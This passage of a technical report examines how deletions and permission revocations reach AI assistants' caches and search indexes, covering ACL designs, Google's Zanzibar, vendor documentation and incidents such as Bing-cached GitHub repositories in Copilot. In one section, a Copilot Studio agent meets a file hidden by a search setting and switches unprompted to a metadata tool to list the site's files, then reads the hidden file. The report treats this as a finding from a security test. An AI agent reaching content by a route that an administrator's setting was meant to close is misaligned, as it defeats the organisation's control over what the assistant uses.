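Cutting the answer lifetime from 24 hours to one shortens the longest delay by 23 hours, but the share of requests for the hourly question that go to the model rises from 4% to 50%, which is 12.5 times as many calls. Syncing every hour instead of every day shortens the delay by the same amount without reducing cache hits, but the connector has to crawl the source 24 times as often. Only syncs that detect deletions shorten the delay. If a full sync runs weekly and the incremental syncs miss deletions, the longest delay is 192 hours with a 24-hour answer lifetime and 169 hours with a one-hour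 lifetime.

The option in the last row has the shortest delay and loses almost no cache hits. When a sync finds that the memo is gone, the system immediately purges the cached answers that used it. If the purge fails, the TTL limits how long those answers remain. The operator can then promise removal within 25 hours and will usually finish much sooner.

### Short-lived web certificates

Web certificates involve a similar choice between expiry and purging. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a domain, and browsers rely on it until it expires. If the matching private key is stolen, the authority that issued the certificate can revoke it, but browsers still have to find out. Many browsers used to check with the authority during each connection and continue if they got no reply, so an attacker who could block the reply could keep using the stolen key.

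The industry has responded partly by shortening certificate lifetimes. The CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, cut the maximum from 398 days to 200 in March 2026. The limit falls to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority, also issues certificates that last about six days and contain no revocation information. Browsers still use revocation lists for longer-lived certificates.

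Certificate expiry works even when an attacker blocks every message, because the browser only needs the end date and a roughly correct clock. A cached answer's TTL protects against lost purges in the same way. Frequent expiry is also less risky for a response cache than for a website, because replacing an expired answer takes only one more model call, while browsers warn visitors away from a site whose certificate has expired.

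The delays add up for certificates too. After checking that an applicant controls a domain, a certificate authority may currently reuse the result for up to 200 days. The certificate can then last another 200 days, so near its expiry it may depend on a check almost 400 days old. From March 2029, the limits will be 10 days for the check and 47 for the certificate, a total of 57 days.

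## How permission changes reach a search index

An assistant with an up-to-date index and cache can still show Joan Pike's memo to the wrong person, because someone's right to read a document can change while the document stays the same. When the head of personnel removes the director from the memo's access-control list (ACL), where the assistant looks up permissions determines how soon it stops using the memo in answers to the director.

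### Three designs

In the simplest design, the connector copies each document's ACL into the index along with its text. Let A(d) be the users and groups on the copied ACL of document d, and G(u) the groups to which user u belongs. Search then considers only documents for which

A(d) ∩ ({u} ∪ G(u)) ≠ ∅.

This test runs inside the index, so it is fast and keeps working when the file store is down. But A(d) and G(u) are only as current as the last sync. If syncs fail for a week, the assistant applies week-old permissions, unless the operator has set a maximum age for them.

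Another design leaves permissions in the source system. The search returns the closest passages, and the assistant checks with the source system whether the user may read each one. A revocation takes effect as soon as the source system applies it. The less a user may read, the more checks the assistant has to make. If the user may read a share p of the matching passages, the assistant must check k/p candidates on average to find k readable ones. Finding ten takes an average of 20 checks for a director who may read half of the passages, but 500 for a site manager who may read 2%. A federated connector also fetches the content live, but Google Cloud warns that search quality may be lower without an index.

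The third design filters by copied ACLs and then rechecks the few results it keeps. AWS's *Document-level access controls* describes it for Amazon Quick, the workplace assistant from Amazon's cloud division:

1. Quick searches the vector index and applies the stored ACLs, which gives a preliminary set of candidates.
2. It asks Google Drive whether the user may read each candidate now.
3. It removes the documents that Google Drive refuses.
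4. It passes the remaining passages to the model.

AWS explains that live permission checks on every document in the index would take too many resources. Filtering by the copied permissions first means the site manager's search needs far fewer live checks. If 99% of the copied permissions are still correct, retrieving ten passages takes about ten checks instead of 500.

A recheck can only remove results, so a passage reaches the model only if both the copied ACL and the current one allow it. Revocations take effect at once, but someone who has just gained access has to wait for the next sync.

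| | Copied ACLs | Live check of every candidate | Filter, then recheck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay after a revocation | Until the next permission sync | Almost none | Almost none |
| Delay after a new grant | Until the next permission sync | Almost none | Until the next permission sync |
| Checks at the source per question | None | Up to hundreds | About one per passage kept |
| If the source is unreachable | Answers continue with ageing permissions | No answers from that source | No answers, if the operator wants to keep the guarantee |

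According to AWS's *Best practices for managing ACLs in knowledge bases*, Quick returns no documents if it can't evaluate their permissions. A customer should ask whether this also applies when the copied ACL allows a document but the live check times out.

The live check also has to run as the person asking. For Google Drive, Quick uses an administrator's service account to impersonate that person. For SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, the person has to sign in, and the sign-in lasts about 90 days, according to AWS's *Document-level access controls* for SharePoint.

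### Why permissions are hard to copy

A document's ACL often names groups rather than people, and groups can contain other groups. To find out whether Martin Kerr may read a site plan, the system may have to follow a chain from the plan to "Construction" to "Site staff" to "Harbour site". Google Cloud requires customers who build their own connectors with identity mapping to resolve such chains into a flat list. With group mapping, the connector doesn't have to list thousands of users on each document, but the firm has to update the flat list whenever a group changes.

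Many files inherit their permissions from a folder, so a change to one folder can affect every file below it. For files in S3, Amazon's cloud storage, a change to folder-level permissions can require reindexing the whole folder structure, according to AWS's *Amazon Quick now supports document-level access controls for ACL support for S3* (2026). When permissions are set for each document instead, changing one document's permissions requires reindexing only that document.

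Sharing links are harder to represent because access may depend on who has used the link. According to Microsoft, when a Microsoft 365 file has a link that works for everyone in the organisation, the file enters a person's own index only after that person opens the link. The link doesn't add the file to the organisation-wide index.

The connector also has to match accounts across systems. If the firm gives a former employee's e-mail address to a new employee before the next sync, the new employee may briefly inherit the former employee's access. AWS warns that this can happen in Quick when the address's previous owner never used its chat. If the previous owner did use the chat, AWS locks access for the reassigned address.

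If a document arrives without an ACL, Quick leaves it out of an S3 knowledge base that uses ACLs. Its predecessor, Amazon Q Business, treats documents indexed without ACLs as public, according to AWS's *How Amazon Q Business connector crawls Amazon RDS (Microsoft SQL Server) ACLs*. Amazon has closed Q Business to new customers.

Copying permissions can also require more access than copying text. Google Cloud's *Connect Microsoft SharePoint Online with data ingestion* explains that permission to read all sites doesn't let the connector see SharePoint's groups and role assignments. The connector needs full control over the sites it indexes, so an intruder who stole its credentials could do more than read files.

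### One person leaves a group

When Joan Pike returns to work, the firm removes Martin Kerr from the group "Harbour site", which gives its members access to 40,000 files. The removal doesn't change the files or their ACLs, so an incremental sync that requests files modified since the last run receives none of the 40,000.

Suppose the index lists individual users on every chunk. At five chunks per file, Kerr's name is on 200,000 chunks. The connector has to reread the permissions of all 40,000 files, which takes about 67 minutes at ten files a second, and then update the chunks. It can't delete Kerr's name everywhere, because he may still have access to some files another way, such as through a direct share, and the list of names doesn't record how he got access.

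If each chunk instead carries the group's name, and a separate table lists the group's members, the system only has to delete Kerr's row from that table. The next identity sync does this, and Kerr loses access to all 40,000 files. In Google's Gemini Enterprise, an administrator can schedule this sync at intervals from 30 minutes to seven days. Google Cloud's incremental syncs don't include identity data or deletions, so running them more often would not remove Kerr any sooner.

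With a live recheck, Kerr loses access immediately, even while the table still lists him as a member. But his search results may be worse until the table is updated. If the ten best candidates for his question all come from the harbour files, the recheck removes them all, and the system has to fetch more candidates or report that it found nothing.

AWS's *Amazon Quick now supports permission verification for ACL-enabled knowledge bases* (2026) describes a tool that lets an administrator enter a user's e-mail address and see whether that person can access a particular document. Checking a few harbour files for Kerr after the change would be sensible, but he might still have access to the rest through routes the check doesn't cover.

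### Zanzibar and the "new enemy" problem

The best published engineering evidence on permission checks at scale comes from *Zanzibar* (Pang, Caceres et al., 2019), which describes the system that stores and checks permissions for Google Drive, Photos, YouTube and hundreds of other services. The system stores each permission as a short statement that a user or group has a relation, such as "viewer", to an object. Rules can derive further permissions from these statements, for example by letting a document inherit the viewers of its folder.

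A system that keeps copies of permissions around the world may apply an outdated copy. Suppose the head of personnel removes Martin Kerr from the memo's ACL at 10:00 and asks a colleague at 10:05 to add Joan Pike's prognosis to the memo. If a distant server still uses the ACL from 9:59, Kerr can read text written after he lost access. Pang and colleagues call this the "new enemy" problem. It can also occur when someone removes a person from a folder and a colleague then moves new documents into it.

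Zanzibar prevents the problem with a token called a zookie, which contains a timestamp. When someone saves new content, the application asks Zanzibar whether that person may make the change and receives a zookie for the time T_c. It stores the zookie together with the content. When someone later tries to read the content, the application sends the zookie with its permission check, and Zanzibar evaluates the check using permissions from a time T, where

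T ≥ T_c.

Kerr's removal happened at time T_r, before T_c, so the check takes it into account. This works only if timestamps reflect the true order of events across data centres, which Google's Spanner database ensures.

The zookie limits how old the permissions used to check access to the content can be, but it does not require the latest ones, so Zanzibar can answer most checks from a nearby copy. The memo's old text has an older zookie, so Kerr might still be able to read it for a short time after his removal. An application can prevent this by requiring permissions at least as recent as the removal.

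A search index can recreate the new enemy problem if it updates text more often than group membership. Gemini Enterprise runs incremental syncs every three hours by default. Suppose an administrator schedules the identity sync for midnight each day. Kerr leaves the group at 9:00, a colleague saves a new cost estimate for the group at 10:00, and an incremental sync indexes it at noon. Kerr can find the estimate for up to 12 hours, although it didn't exist when he left.

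The operator could prevent this by applying Zanzibar's rule to the index and withholding each new chunk until the identity data is at least as recent as the text. In this example, the estimate would stay out of everyone's search results until after midnight. More frequent identity syncs would shorten that wait.

#### Scale, speed and availability

At the time of the paper, Zanzibar stored more than two trillion permission statements, totaling nearly 100 terabytes, and copied them to more than 30 locations. Over 10,000 servers answered more than ten million queries a second. During one week in December 2018, permission checks peaked at about 4.2 million a second.

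| Share of checks | Response time at the week's peak |
|---|---|
| 50% | Within about 3 ms |
| 95% | Within about 11 ms |
| 99% | Within about 20 ms |
| 99.9% | Within about 93 ms |

These times are for checks with zookies more than ten seconds old, which Zanzibar can usually answer within the same region. Checks that need fresher permissions often involve another region and take longer, but they were about a hundred times rarer.

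A search often needs tens to hundreds of permission checks and has to wait for the slowest. If each check independently has a 1% chance of taking more than 20 ms, a search with 100 parallel checks has a 63% chance of waiting longer than that (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). With ten checks, the chance is about 10%. Even a 93 ms wait is short compared with the seconds a language model takes to write an answer, so speed alone is a weak reason for an assistant to skip rechecking ten results.

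Zanzibar was available more than 99.999% of the time over three years, with less than two minutes of global downtime per quarter. Google counted a permission check as successful if the answer came within five seconds, or within 15 seconds if the check needed very recent data. Some checks counted as successful would therefore be too slow for an ordinary search page.

Zanzibar also handles nested groups, using an index called Leopard. Leopard stores which groups each user belongs to directly, and which groups each larger group contains at any depth. A user belongs to a group if the user's list and the group's list overlap. Removing Kerr from "Harbour site" changes one membership entry, but detaching a large group from another can change many stored links. Pang and colleagues report that a single change to a permission statement can require tens of thousands of updates to Leopard.

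Google measured these figures on its own service, and they cover permissions that its applications store in Zanzibar. They don't show how quickly an outside assistant can check permissions on a SharePoint site. If the building firm copied SharePoint's permissions into a service like Zanzibar, the checks might be fast, but a revocation wouldn't affect them until it reached that service.

#### What others have built on it

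Google built its Cloud Identity and Access Management service on top of Zanzibar. Airbnb and Carta developed their own versions, according to the identity company Auth0. OpenFGA's *What is Google Zanzibar?*, updated in August 2026, presents OpenFGA as an implementation of the same design for other developers.

A RAG assistant can send the passages it has found to a permission service such as Zanzibar for a final check. It can also use Zanzibar's Watch feature, which streams permission changes in order, to update the ACLs in its index without crawling every document. Applications that use Zanzibar already build search indexes with Expand, which lists all the users and groups with access to an object. Both the final check and Watch can give a RAG system current permissions, provided the source system records its changes in the service.

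### What current products document

Suppliers describe their permission delays in different ways, and few give a maximum. Microsoft's *Support permission sync missed in incremental crawl* (2025) concerns the Copilot connectors that copy content from outside sources. These connectors used to update permissions only during a full crawl, which by default ran once a day for most connectors. Microsoft scheduled more frequent, incremental permission updates for general release in July 2026 and listed them as launched by October. An older Microsoft FAQ still describes incremental crawls as unable to process permission changes, so a customer should check which behaviour its connector has.

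For files already in Microsoft 365, Microsoft states that Copilot uses the same access controls as its other services. New files on shared SharePoint sites enter the index daily and edits enter it immediately, but these times don't apply to permission changes. Microsoft's *Security risks for customers using other AI tools*, a white paper with test results from May 2026, lists "immediate authorization updates" as an advantage of Copilot. In it, Microsoft criticises the synced connectors of ChatGPT Enterprise and Gemini Enterprise for applying SharePoint permissions as of the last sync.

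The white paper promotes Microsoft's product. Its tests don't measure how long a revocation takes, though one of them covers a setting that hides sites from search. The paper's criticism also applies to Microsoft's own connectors when they copy permissions from elsewhere. Its advice to check permissions at query time is sound for either company.

Amazon announced the combined design for Google Drive on 13 April 2026, in AWS's *Amazon Quick now supports document-level access controls for Google Drive knowledge bases* (2026). According to the announcement, the live check protects against outdated or incorrectly mapped permissions. AWS documents the same two stages for Google Drive in Amazon Bedrock, its service for companies that build their own assistants.

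Glean's *Connector refresh rates* lists default refresh schedules in unusual detail for an independent supplier, with separate schedules for content and for users and groups. Glean warns that these schedules are not guarantees and that a crawl can take longer than its scheduled interval.

| Product and source | How it applies permissions | Documented delay for a revocation | Date of documentation |
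|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's own files | Microsoft 365 access controls | "Immediate", with no measured time | Tests from May 2026 |
| Copilot connectors, outside sources | Copied ACLs | Previously about a day by default; now shorter, with no stated maximum | October 2026 |
| Gemini Enterprise, indexed sources | Copied ACLs and group memberships | For group changes, the identity sync interval: 30 minutes to 7 days | Undated |
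| Amazon Quick, Google Drive and SharePoint | Copied ACLs, then a live check | None stated for the live check; copied ACLs refresh every 24 hours by default | April 2026 for Google Drive; SharePoint page undated |
| Amazon Quick, S3 | Copied ACLs | Until the next sync, every 24 hours by default | Undated |
| Glean, Google Drive groups | Separate identity refresh | 1 hour by default, plus processing | Undated |
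| Glean, Microsoft 365 groups | Separate identity refresh | 3 hours by default, plus processing | Undated |
| Glean, Okta groups | Separate identity refresh | 23 hours by default, plus processing | Undated |

Glean's range shows why an operator can't quote a single delay for the whole assistant. If the building firm manages its groups in Okta, a login service, Kerr's removal could take most of a day to reach the index, even if the connector checks the files themselves every hour. Any delay in a shared answer cache adds to that time.

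### Research on access control in RAG

Some researchers want language models to help decide who may see what. *ARBITER* (2025) gives a model a few examples of roles and permitted content, then uses it to check questions and answers and to guide retrieval. This could help with documents that nobody has classified. In a test with synthetic roles, the system reached 85% accuracy and an F1 score of 89%, which the paper describes as not yet good enough for deployment.

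F1 combines missed cases and false alarms into one score, 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives. If both figures describe the same 100 yes-or-no decisions, 15 were wrong, about 61 were true positives and about 24 were true negatives. If a positive is a decision to allow access, the system could have allowed between none and 15 of 39 forbidden requests (38%), depending on how the errors divide. A copied ACL may be out of date, but it doesn't introduce this kind of error, so a model's judgement is better suited to restricting access further than to granting it.

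*Permit* (2026) applies permissions by modifying the model's internal representations as it generates text, and can work alongside ordinary role-based rules. This may allow finer control than removing whole documents. But if an operator used it without first filtering the documents, a passage the user isn't allowed to see would still enter the prompt and possibly the logs.

Filtering whole documents also leaves gaps. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) includes AC-RAG, which adds fine-grained authorisation, and Retrieval Pivot, which checks permission at every step through a graph of linked facts. Without those checks, a search can start from a permitted fact, such as the harbour site's address, and follow a link to a forbidden one, such as the site manager's sick leave. The survey finds that access and privacy controls commonly reduce a system's speed, usefulness or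 search quality.

*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* likewise favours filtering individual entities and checking permissions again just before text reaches the model. It also points out that permission checks don't stop indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document. If the user is allowed to read that document, even a perfect ACL check lets it through.

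An answer can also have more than one reader. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that a RAG system has to check the permissions of everyone involved in an interaction. For a set P of participants, every document in the prompt should belong to

⋂ Readable(u), for all u in P.

If the director asks about the harbour site in a group chat with a site manager, the assistant should leave out the memo because the site manager isn't allowed to read it. A system that checks only the asker's permissions would disclose it.

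The paper applies an equally strict rule to fine-tuned models, which are trained further on a company's documents. A person may use such a model only if they may read every document in its training data. If the firm trained a model on 10,000 documents including the memo, at most four people could use it. If one of them later lost access to any of those documents, they would also lose access to the model. The rule is easy to verify, but it makes fine-tuning impractical for documents with very different readers. A search index can instead apply permissions to each document separately.

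### Text that has already left the index

A recheck controls which passages enter the next prompt, but it does not affect text the assistant has already written. Suppose the director asks about the harbour site on Monday and loses access to the memo on Tuesday. On Wednesday, the director returns to the same conversation and asks, "Why is she away?" Search excludes the memo, but the assistant also sends the model the earlier messages, which mention the operation, so the model can answer without searching.

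AWS's *Troubleshooting clickable links* describes a partial safeguard in Amazon Q Business. If a user opens an old conversation and clicks a source whose permissions have since changed, the product does not open the file once a sync has updated the index. The user can evidently still browse the conversation, so the safeguard protects the document but not what the assistant has already written from it.

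An operator could store the sources of every message and, before each new reply, remove messages whose sources the user may no longer read. The operator then has to decide which replies depend on a source. Under Ameur and colleagues' lineage rule, a reply depends on everything in the model's context. If a memo's contents enter a conversation at the third of 40 replies and stay in the context, an operator following this rule has to remove that reply and the 37 after it when the user loses access to the memo. Removing only the third reply would preserve more of the conversation, but later replies might repeat the memo's contents in other words.

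The same applies to an agent's long-term memory, where the note "Pike on leave from 1 June" may have no ACL. In its white paper, Microsoft recommends that other companies' assistants quickly purge or re-encrypt cached content after a revocation. The agent can do this for the note only if it has a record linking the note to the memo. Nobody can purge what the director remembers or has copied into a private e-mail.

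A saved summary can pass a live permission check and still disclose the memo. Suppose the director, while still allowed to read the memo, asks an agent to write a staffing plan and save it in a folder open to all site managers. The plan mentions the operation. When a site manager later asks about staffing, the assistant checks the plan's permissions, and the file store correctly confirms that the site manager may read it. Removing the director from the memo's ACL doesn't change the plan's permissions.

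The agent could prevent the disclosure by limiting the plan's readers to people who may read all its sources. Because the memo is one of those sources, at most four people could then read the plan, but it is meant for all site managers. The agent could instead treat everyone with access to the folder as a participant and leave the memo out when it writes the plan. It would have to do this before saving the file, and check again if someone later moved the plan to a folder with more readers.

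## What has been seen in deployed assistants

A live permission check protects a document only if the assistant queries the system that stores it. An assistant that searches the web usually reads a search engine's copies instead, which can outlast the original page. The largest published case involves Microsoft's public Copilot assistant, Microsoft's search engine Bing, and GitHub, a site where programmers store projects in folders called repositories.

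### Private repositories in Bing's cache

In August 2024, researchers at Lasso, an Israeli company that sells security products for generative AI, saw a LinkedIn post claiming that OpenAI was training on private GitHub repositories and exposing their contents. According to Lasso's *Wayback Copilot* (2025), the repository in question had once been public, and Bing still listed its pages. On GitHub, those pages returned a "404 not found" error, which GitHub returns for both deleted and private repositories. ChatGPT, which used Bing for its web searches, only made up plausible contents based on the repository's name.

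The researchers then searched Bing for Lasso's own repositories and found one that had briefly been public by mistake. ChatGPT's answers sometimes confirmed that the repository existed but included no data from it. Copilot returned real content from it. Bing had saved copies of the pages on a separate Microsoft domain, and anyone could open them using a small arrow beside a search result.

To find out how many other repositories were affected, Lasso took four steps:

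1. It used a public log of GitHub activity to list the repositories that belonged to an organisation and had been public at any point in 2024.
2. It requested each one from GitHub and kept those that returned a 404 error.
3. It searched Bing for each of these and saved any cached pages.
4. It scanned the saved pages for access keys and for the names of internal software packages.

Lasso found cached pages from 20,580 repositories belonging to 16,290 organisations. The pages contained more than 300 keys, tokens and other secrets. They also named more than 100 internal packages. An attacker can publish a malicious package under one of those names, and the company's software may install it.

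These figures come from Bing's cache, so Lasso's claim that Copilot could reach all 20,580 repositories is an inference. Its post describes retrieving contents from only two repositories through Copilot itself. Lasso counted a repository even if Bing had kept only one page of it, so the total doesn't show how much of each project remained in the cache.

The harm is also hard to judge from the total. At most about 1.5% of the repositories contained any of the 300 secrets. Anyone could have copied a key while its repository was public, so the owner had to replace it whatever Bing did. Lasso advised the affected organisations to replace their keys.

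#### Microsoft's response

Lasso told Microsoft about the problem in November 2024. Microsoft rated it low severity and called the caching behaviour "acceptable", according to TechCrunch's *Thousands of exposed GitHub repositories, now private, can still be accessed* (2025). Microsoft did not answer TechCrunch's questions, so its reasoning is known only from Lasso's account.

The rating has some justification, since the pages had been public and Bing openly offered cached copies of web pages. But a company that corrects a mistake within an hour can reasonably hope that few people saw the page in that time. The cache extended the exposure by months in some cases, and Copilot let people find the material without knowing that the cache existed.

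Microsoft then removed the links to cached pages and closed the domain that held them. Accounts of the timing differ. Lasso's post gives a period of two weeks after its report, TechCrunch dates the removal of the links to December 2024, and a Lasso press release (2025) dates the restriction to January 2025.

On 14 January 2025, after Microsoft had closed the cache to people, Lasso tried Copilot again. Microsoft had just sued a group over software that bypassed the safety controls of its cloud AI products, and the software's repository had disappeared from GitHub. Copilot still returned code from the repository because Microsoft had not purged the withdrawn pages or stopped Copilot from reading them.

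The retest covered one repository within weeks of the fix, so it doesn't show whether Copilot would have kept the copy indefinitely or the copy was about to expire. Neither company appears to have published a later test, so it is unclear whether Copilot can still read such pages.

### How long Microsoft 365 Copilot remembered deleted files

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version, searches a company's own files, and one experiment has measured how long deletions take to affect its answers. In *ConfusedPilot*, RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024) stored test documents in SharePoint, deleted some of them, and kept asking Copilot the same question until its answer changed. They also tried removing the relevant text while leaving the document in place. Some of the documents were ordinary, and the others contained planted false information.

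| What the researchers did | Planted document | Ordinary document |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted the whole document | 42 seconds | 164 seconds |
| Removed the text but kept the document | 74 seconds | 183 seconds |

Copilot kept using the old text for about 40 seconds to three minutes. It is unclear why ordinary documents lasted longer. In an example with a planted sales report, Copilot's answer still cited the deleted file, but the link no longer worked.

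The delay also depended on what the user asked Copilot to do. For a time after a whole document was deleted, Copilot could still answer questions from it but could not use it to write a new document. An auditor who tested only document writing would have concluded that deletion took effect at once.

A three-minute delay is short compared with the daily or weekly syncs of many connectors, but the test used files in Microsoft's own store and dates from 2024. RoyChowdhury and colleagues timed deletions and edits but not the withdrawal of one reader's permission, so their figures neither support nor contradict Microsoft's description of authorisation updates as "immediate".

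### A file hidden from search

Restricted Content Discovery is a SharePoint setting that keeps a site's files out of Copilot and company-wide search without changing who may open them. Consultants often recommend it as a stopgap for sites whose permissions need cleaning up. Julian Kusenberg and Tomislav Karafilov tested the setting and published the result in November 2026 as "Restricted Content Discovery Hid the File. The Agent Took Another Route". Heil (2026) summarises their test in *Restricted Content Discovery Hides Files. It Doesn’t Stop Your Agents*.

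They turned on the setting for a site with two Word documents and searched for a distinctive keyword, using an account with full access to both files. SharePoint's company-wide search found nothing, and neither did Copilot Chat or Copilot Search. A search from within the site found the file, which matches Microsoft's documentation.

The testers then asked the same thing of an agent they had built with Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making custom assistants. The agent had the site as a knowledge source. It tried a keyword search, a search by meaning and several variations, but found nothing. It then switched, unprompted, to a tool that filters files by their metadata and listed the site's files by modification date. The hidden file was on the list, and the agent read it and wrote a summary with citations.

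The agent didn't bypass any permission, because the user could have opened the file anyway. Suppose an agent has n tools, and tool i can reach the set of documents Tᵢ. For user u, the agent can draw on

Readable(u) ∩ (T₁ ∪ T₂ ∪ … ∪ Tₙ).

Hiding a file removes it from some of the sets Tᵢ. In this test, the hidden file did not appear in either kind of search but still appeared in the file listing. Revocation removes the file from Readable(u), so no tool can return it, provided each tool checks current permissions.

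The test covered two documents in one organisation's Microsoft 365 environment. Heil lists open questions, including whether Microsoft intended this behaviour, whether an agent behaves the same way once published to other users, and how the agent fetched the file's text. The testers also didn't try a site open to a large group. That case matters most in practice, because a firm would use the setting to keep a carelessly shared personnel site out of Copilot, and an agent acting for any employee might still find the files.

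*Como RCD afecta a Microsoft 365 Copilot y Copilot en SharePoint!* (2026), a video from the Spanish-language blog Pasión por la tecnología, shows that when the setting is on, files a user has recently viewed, edited or shared also disappear from Copilot and Microsoft Search. The Copilot button and AI menus disappear from the site as well. But the agent in Kusenberg and Karafilov's test did not need the button, because its makers had connected it directly to the site.

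Content hidden by a search setting also stays hidden only while that setting exists. Microsoft will retire an older one, Restricted SharePoint Search, on 31 January 2027. Warnolf (2026), in *Copilot Search i SharePoint och OneDrive*, warns that organisations using it will then find content hidden since Copilot arrived searchable again. If the building firm had relied on this setting to keep the memo about Joan Pike's operation out of Copilot, the memo would reappear in search results for everyone with permission to open it. An ACL that denied those people access would still apply after the setting was retired.

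Heil recommends correcting the permissions first. For sites that have to stay closed in the meantime, he suggests Restricted Access Control, a separate setting that limits who can open the site. He also advises testing an agent as its maker, as an ordinary member of the site and as someone without access.

### Deleted files in OpenAI's file search

OpenAI offers developers a ready-made search index called a "vector store". Developers upload files to it, and an assistant searches them with a tool called file search. OpenAI's *Delete file* describes the delete command as removing a file "from all vector stores".

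Tavakoli and Sanderson's only source for their report of snippets from a deleted file is a 2025 thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *File_search returns results from deleted files*. One reply calls the fault "known", describes OpenAI as unresponsive, and suggests causes such as slow propagation between databases. Another links the fault to files that never finish processing. Both explanations are guesses by people who couldn't see inside the service.

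Other customers have described much the same thing, with varying care. The most convincing account is a post in *Not able to delete Assistant Files (v2)*. Its author deleted some files and confirmed that they were gone from both the web interface and the API's file list, then asked the assistant for their first line, which it gave accurately. A model can't easily guess the first line of a private file, so this is good evidence that a copy survived.

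*Assistant Retains Removed File's Knowledge* reports only that, in a new conversation, an assistant still gave information contained in a removed file. It includes no example, so a reader can't rule out that the model learned the facts in training.

A post in *The Assistant API responds by including the non-existent file in the annotation* reports that references to deleted files stopped when the user disconnected the vector store from the assistant and returned when the user reconnected it. The surviving copy was therefore probably in the vector store, not in the assistant's conversation history. The same user did not have this problem with a custom GPT, a personalised assistant within ChatGPT.

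In 2026, customers reported a different fault. When they used the command that detaches a file from one vector store, the service returned "deleted: true", but the file stayed on the store's list. *Vector Store file delete is not removing the file from vector store* includes the full command and response. In *Unable to delete or load Vector Store files*, one person reproduced the fault and found that the service usually failed to detach the file. Another reported it across a whole organisation's projects.

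Checking the file list after each deletion would reveal the 2026 fault but not the older one, in which search returned text from files no longer on the list. An operator would have to search for the deleted file's wording to catch the older fault.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have publicly confirmed a fix for either fault. In the second 2026 thread, a reply apparently written on the company's behalf promised an update, and a later one apologised for the delay. The posts give enough reason to believe that several customers' files remained after they should have been removed, but they don't establish the cause or whether it was the same in every case.

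Google's equivalent service has also had deletion problems, but the reported one was easier to notice. In *Issues with deleting File Search Stores and indexed documents*, Daze describes trying to delete a store with many documents and receiving the error "service unavailable". An operator who sees this error at least learns that the data is still there and can try again, while one who receives a false "deleted: true" has no reason to retry.

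### Access that was too broad all along

On 1 December 2026, a technology adviser posted a comic sketch on TikTok in which an employee named Brenda asks Copilot for help with her goals for next quarter. Copilot finds a file called "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share" and suggests she plan around losing her job in February. In the Fortune article *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke*, John (2026) uses the sketch to explain oversharing, which means giving people access to more documents than anyone intended.

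Microsoft states that its workplace Copilot shows users only what they already have permission to view. Many employees have permission to view far more than they know, through sites open to the whole company, public links and group memberships that nobody has reviewed for years. Before assistants, few people spent the hours of searching it would have taken to find a document such as a restructuring plan.

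Brenda's assistant hasn't broken any deletion or revocation guarantee. Nobody had deleted the plan or withdrawn her access to it, so she would still see it even if an operator updated the index every second and rechecked every permission. The company has to narrow the permissions before the speed of revocation matters.

An investigator can usually tell the two problems apart by checking whether the user could open the document at its source when the assistant answered. If so, the user had permission, even if granting it was unwise. If not, a deletion or revocation had failed to reach some copy of the document.

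A rule can also restrict the assistant without restricting the user. In February 2026, according to John, Microsoft acknowledged that a code error had let Copilot Chat summarise e-mails labelled confidential in users' own Sent Items and Drafts folders. Nobody saw a message they weren't allowed to see, but the assistant processed text that company policies should have blocked it from using. Microsoft said it had addressed the error.

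| Case | Could the user open the source? | What failed |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub repositories in Copilot | No | Withdrawal did not reach Bing's copies |
| Deleted SharePoint test files | No | Deletion reached the answers minutes late |
| Deleted files in OpenAI's file search | No | Deletion did not reach a searchable copy |
| Restricted Content Discovery | Yes | Hiding did not cover every tool |
| Confidential e-mails in Copilot Chat | Yes | A restriction on the assistant |
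| Brenda's restructuring plan (fictional) | Yes | The original decision about access |

The distinction affects what a firm should do after an incident. If a site manager learns of Joan Pike's operation because the memo was in a folder open to all staff, purging caches and speeding up the connector would not fix the problem. If the memo's ACL had already excluded the site manager for a month, reviewing the folder's permissions would find nothing wrong.

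### From incidents to a failure rate

One well-documented case is enough to prove that a failure can happen. It says little about how often. The number of published reports R depends on the number of deletions N, the share that fail f, the chance d that someone detects a failure, and the chance p that this person publishes it:

R = N × f × d × p.

Outsiders usually know only R, the number of public reports. Ten reports would mean about 100 failures if one failure in ten led to a report, but about 100,000 if only one in 10,000 did. Customers have no reason to post on a forum about deletions that work, and they can't report silent failures they haven't noticed.

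Lasso came closest to measuring a rate, since its second step must have produced the number of repositories that had become private or disappeared. However, its post gives only the number with cached pages. Bing had kept pages from about 21% of the repositories if the total was 100,000, but about 2% if it was a million. Outside researchers can no longer repeat the count in the same way, because Microsoft's fix closed the public cache that Lasso used.

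The parties' interests also affect what they make public and how they describe it. Lasso's press release calls its finding a "critical exposure" and ends with a description of its products. It also refers throughout to "private" repositories, although all of them had once been public. Microsoft, which ran both the search engine and the assistant, had an equally obvious interest in a low severity rating. Neither severity label adds much to the facts Lasso recorded.

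Legal risk can also affect what researchers publish. Lasso first named Amazon Web Services among the affected organisations. Amazon denied this after TechCrunch's article appeared, and Lasso removed the name on its lawyers' advice but stood by its research. The OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Exposes Private GitHub Data* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents with a machine-written summary, lists Amazon as affected but omits the denial. The entry, the article and Lasso's post all report the same measurement, so they amount to one finding.

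Evidence about oversharing has a similar weakness. Michael Bargury, the technology chief of Zenity, told Fortune that the company had seen "many cases" of agents revealing information to employees who shouldn't have access to it. Zenity sells software to control such agents and raised $125 million in August 2026. Bargury may well be right, since a security company sees incidents that its customers would never publicise. But the article gives no number and names no customer, so nobody else can check the claim.

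Academic researchers and independent testers are also biased, because failures are more interesting to write about than working systems. Kusenberg and Karafilov's test is more useful than most because it includes the searches that found nothing, which show what the setting does achieve. Estimating f would require sampling deletions before knowing their outcome, as Facebook did with its cache deletes. Only the operator of a hosted assistant has the full list of deletions to sample from.

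## What operators report and promise about deletion

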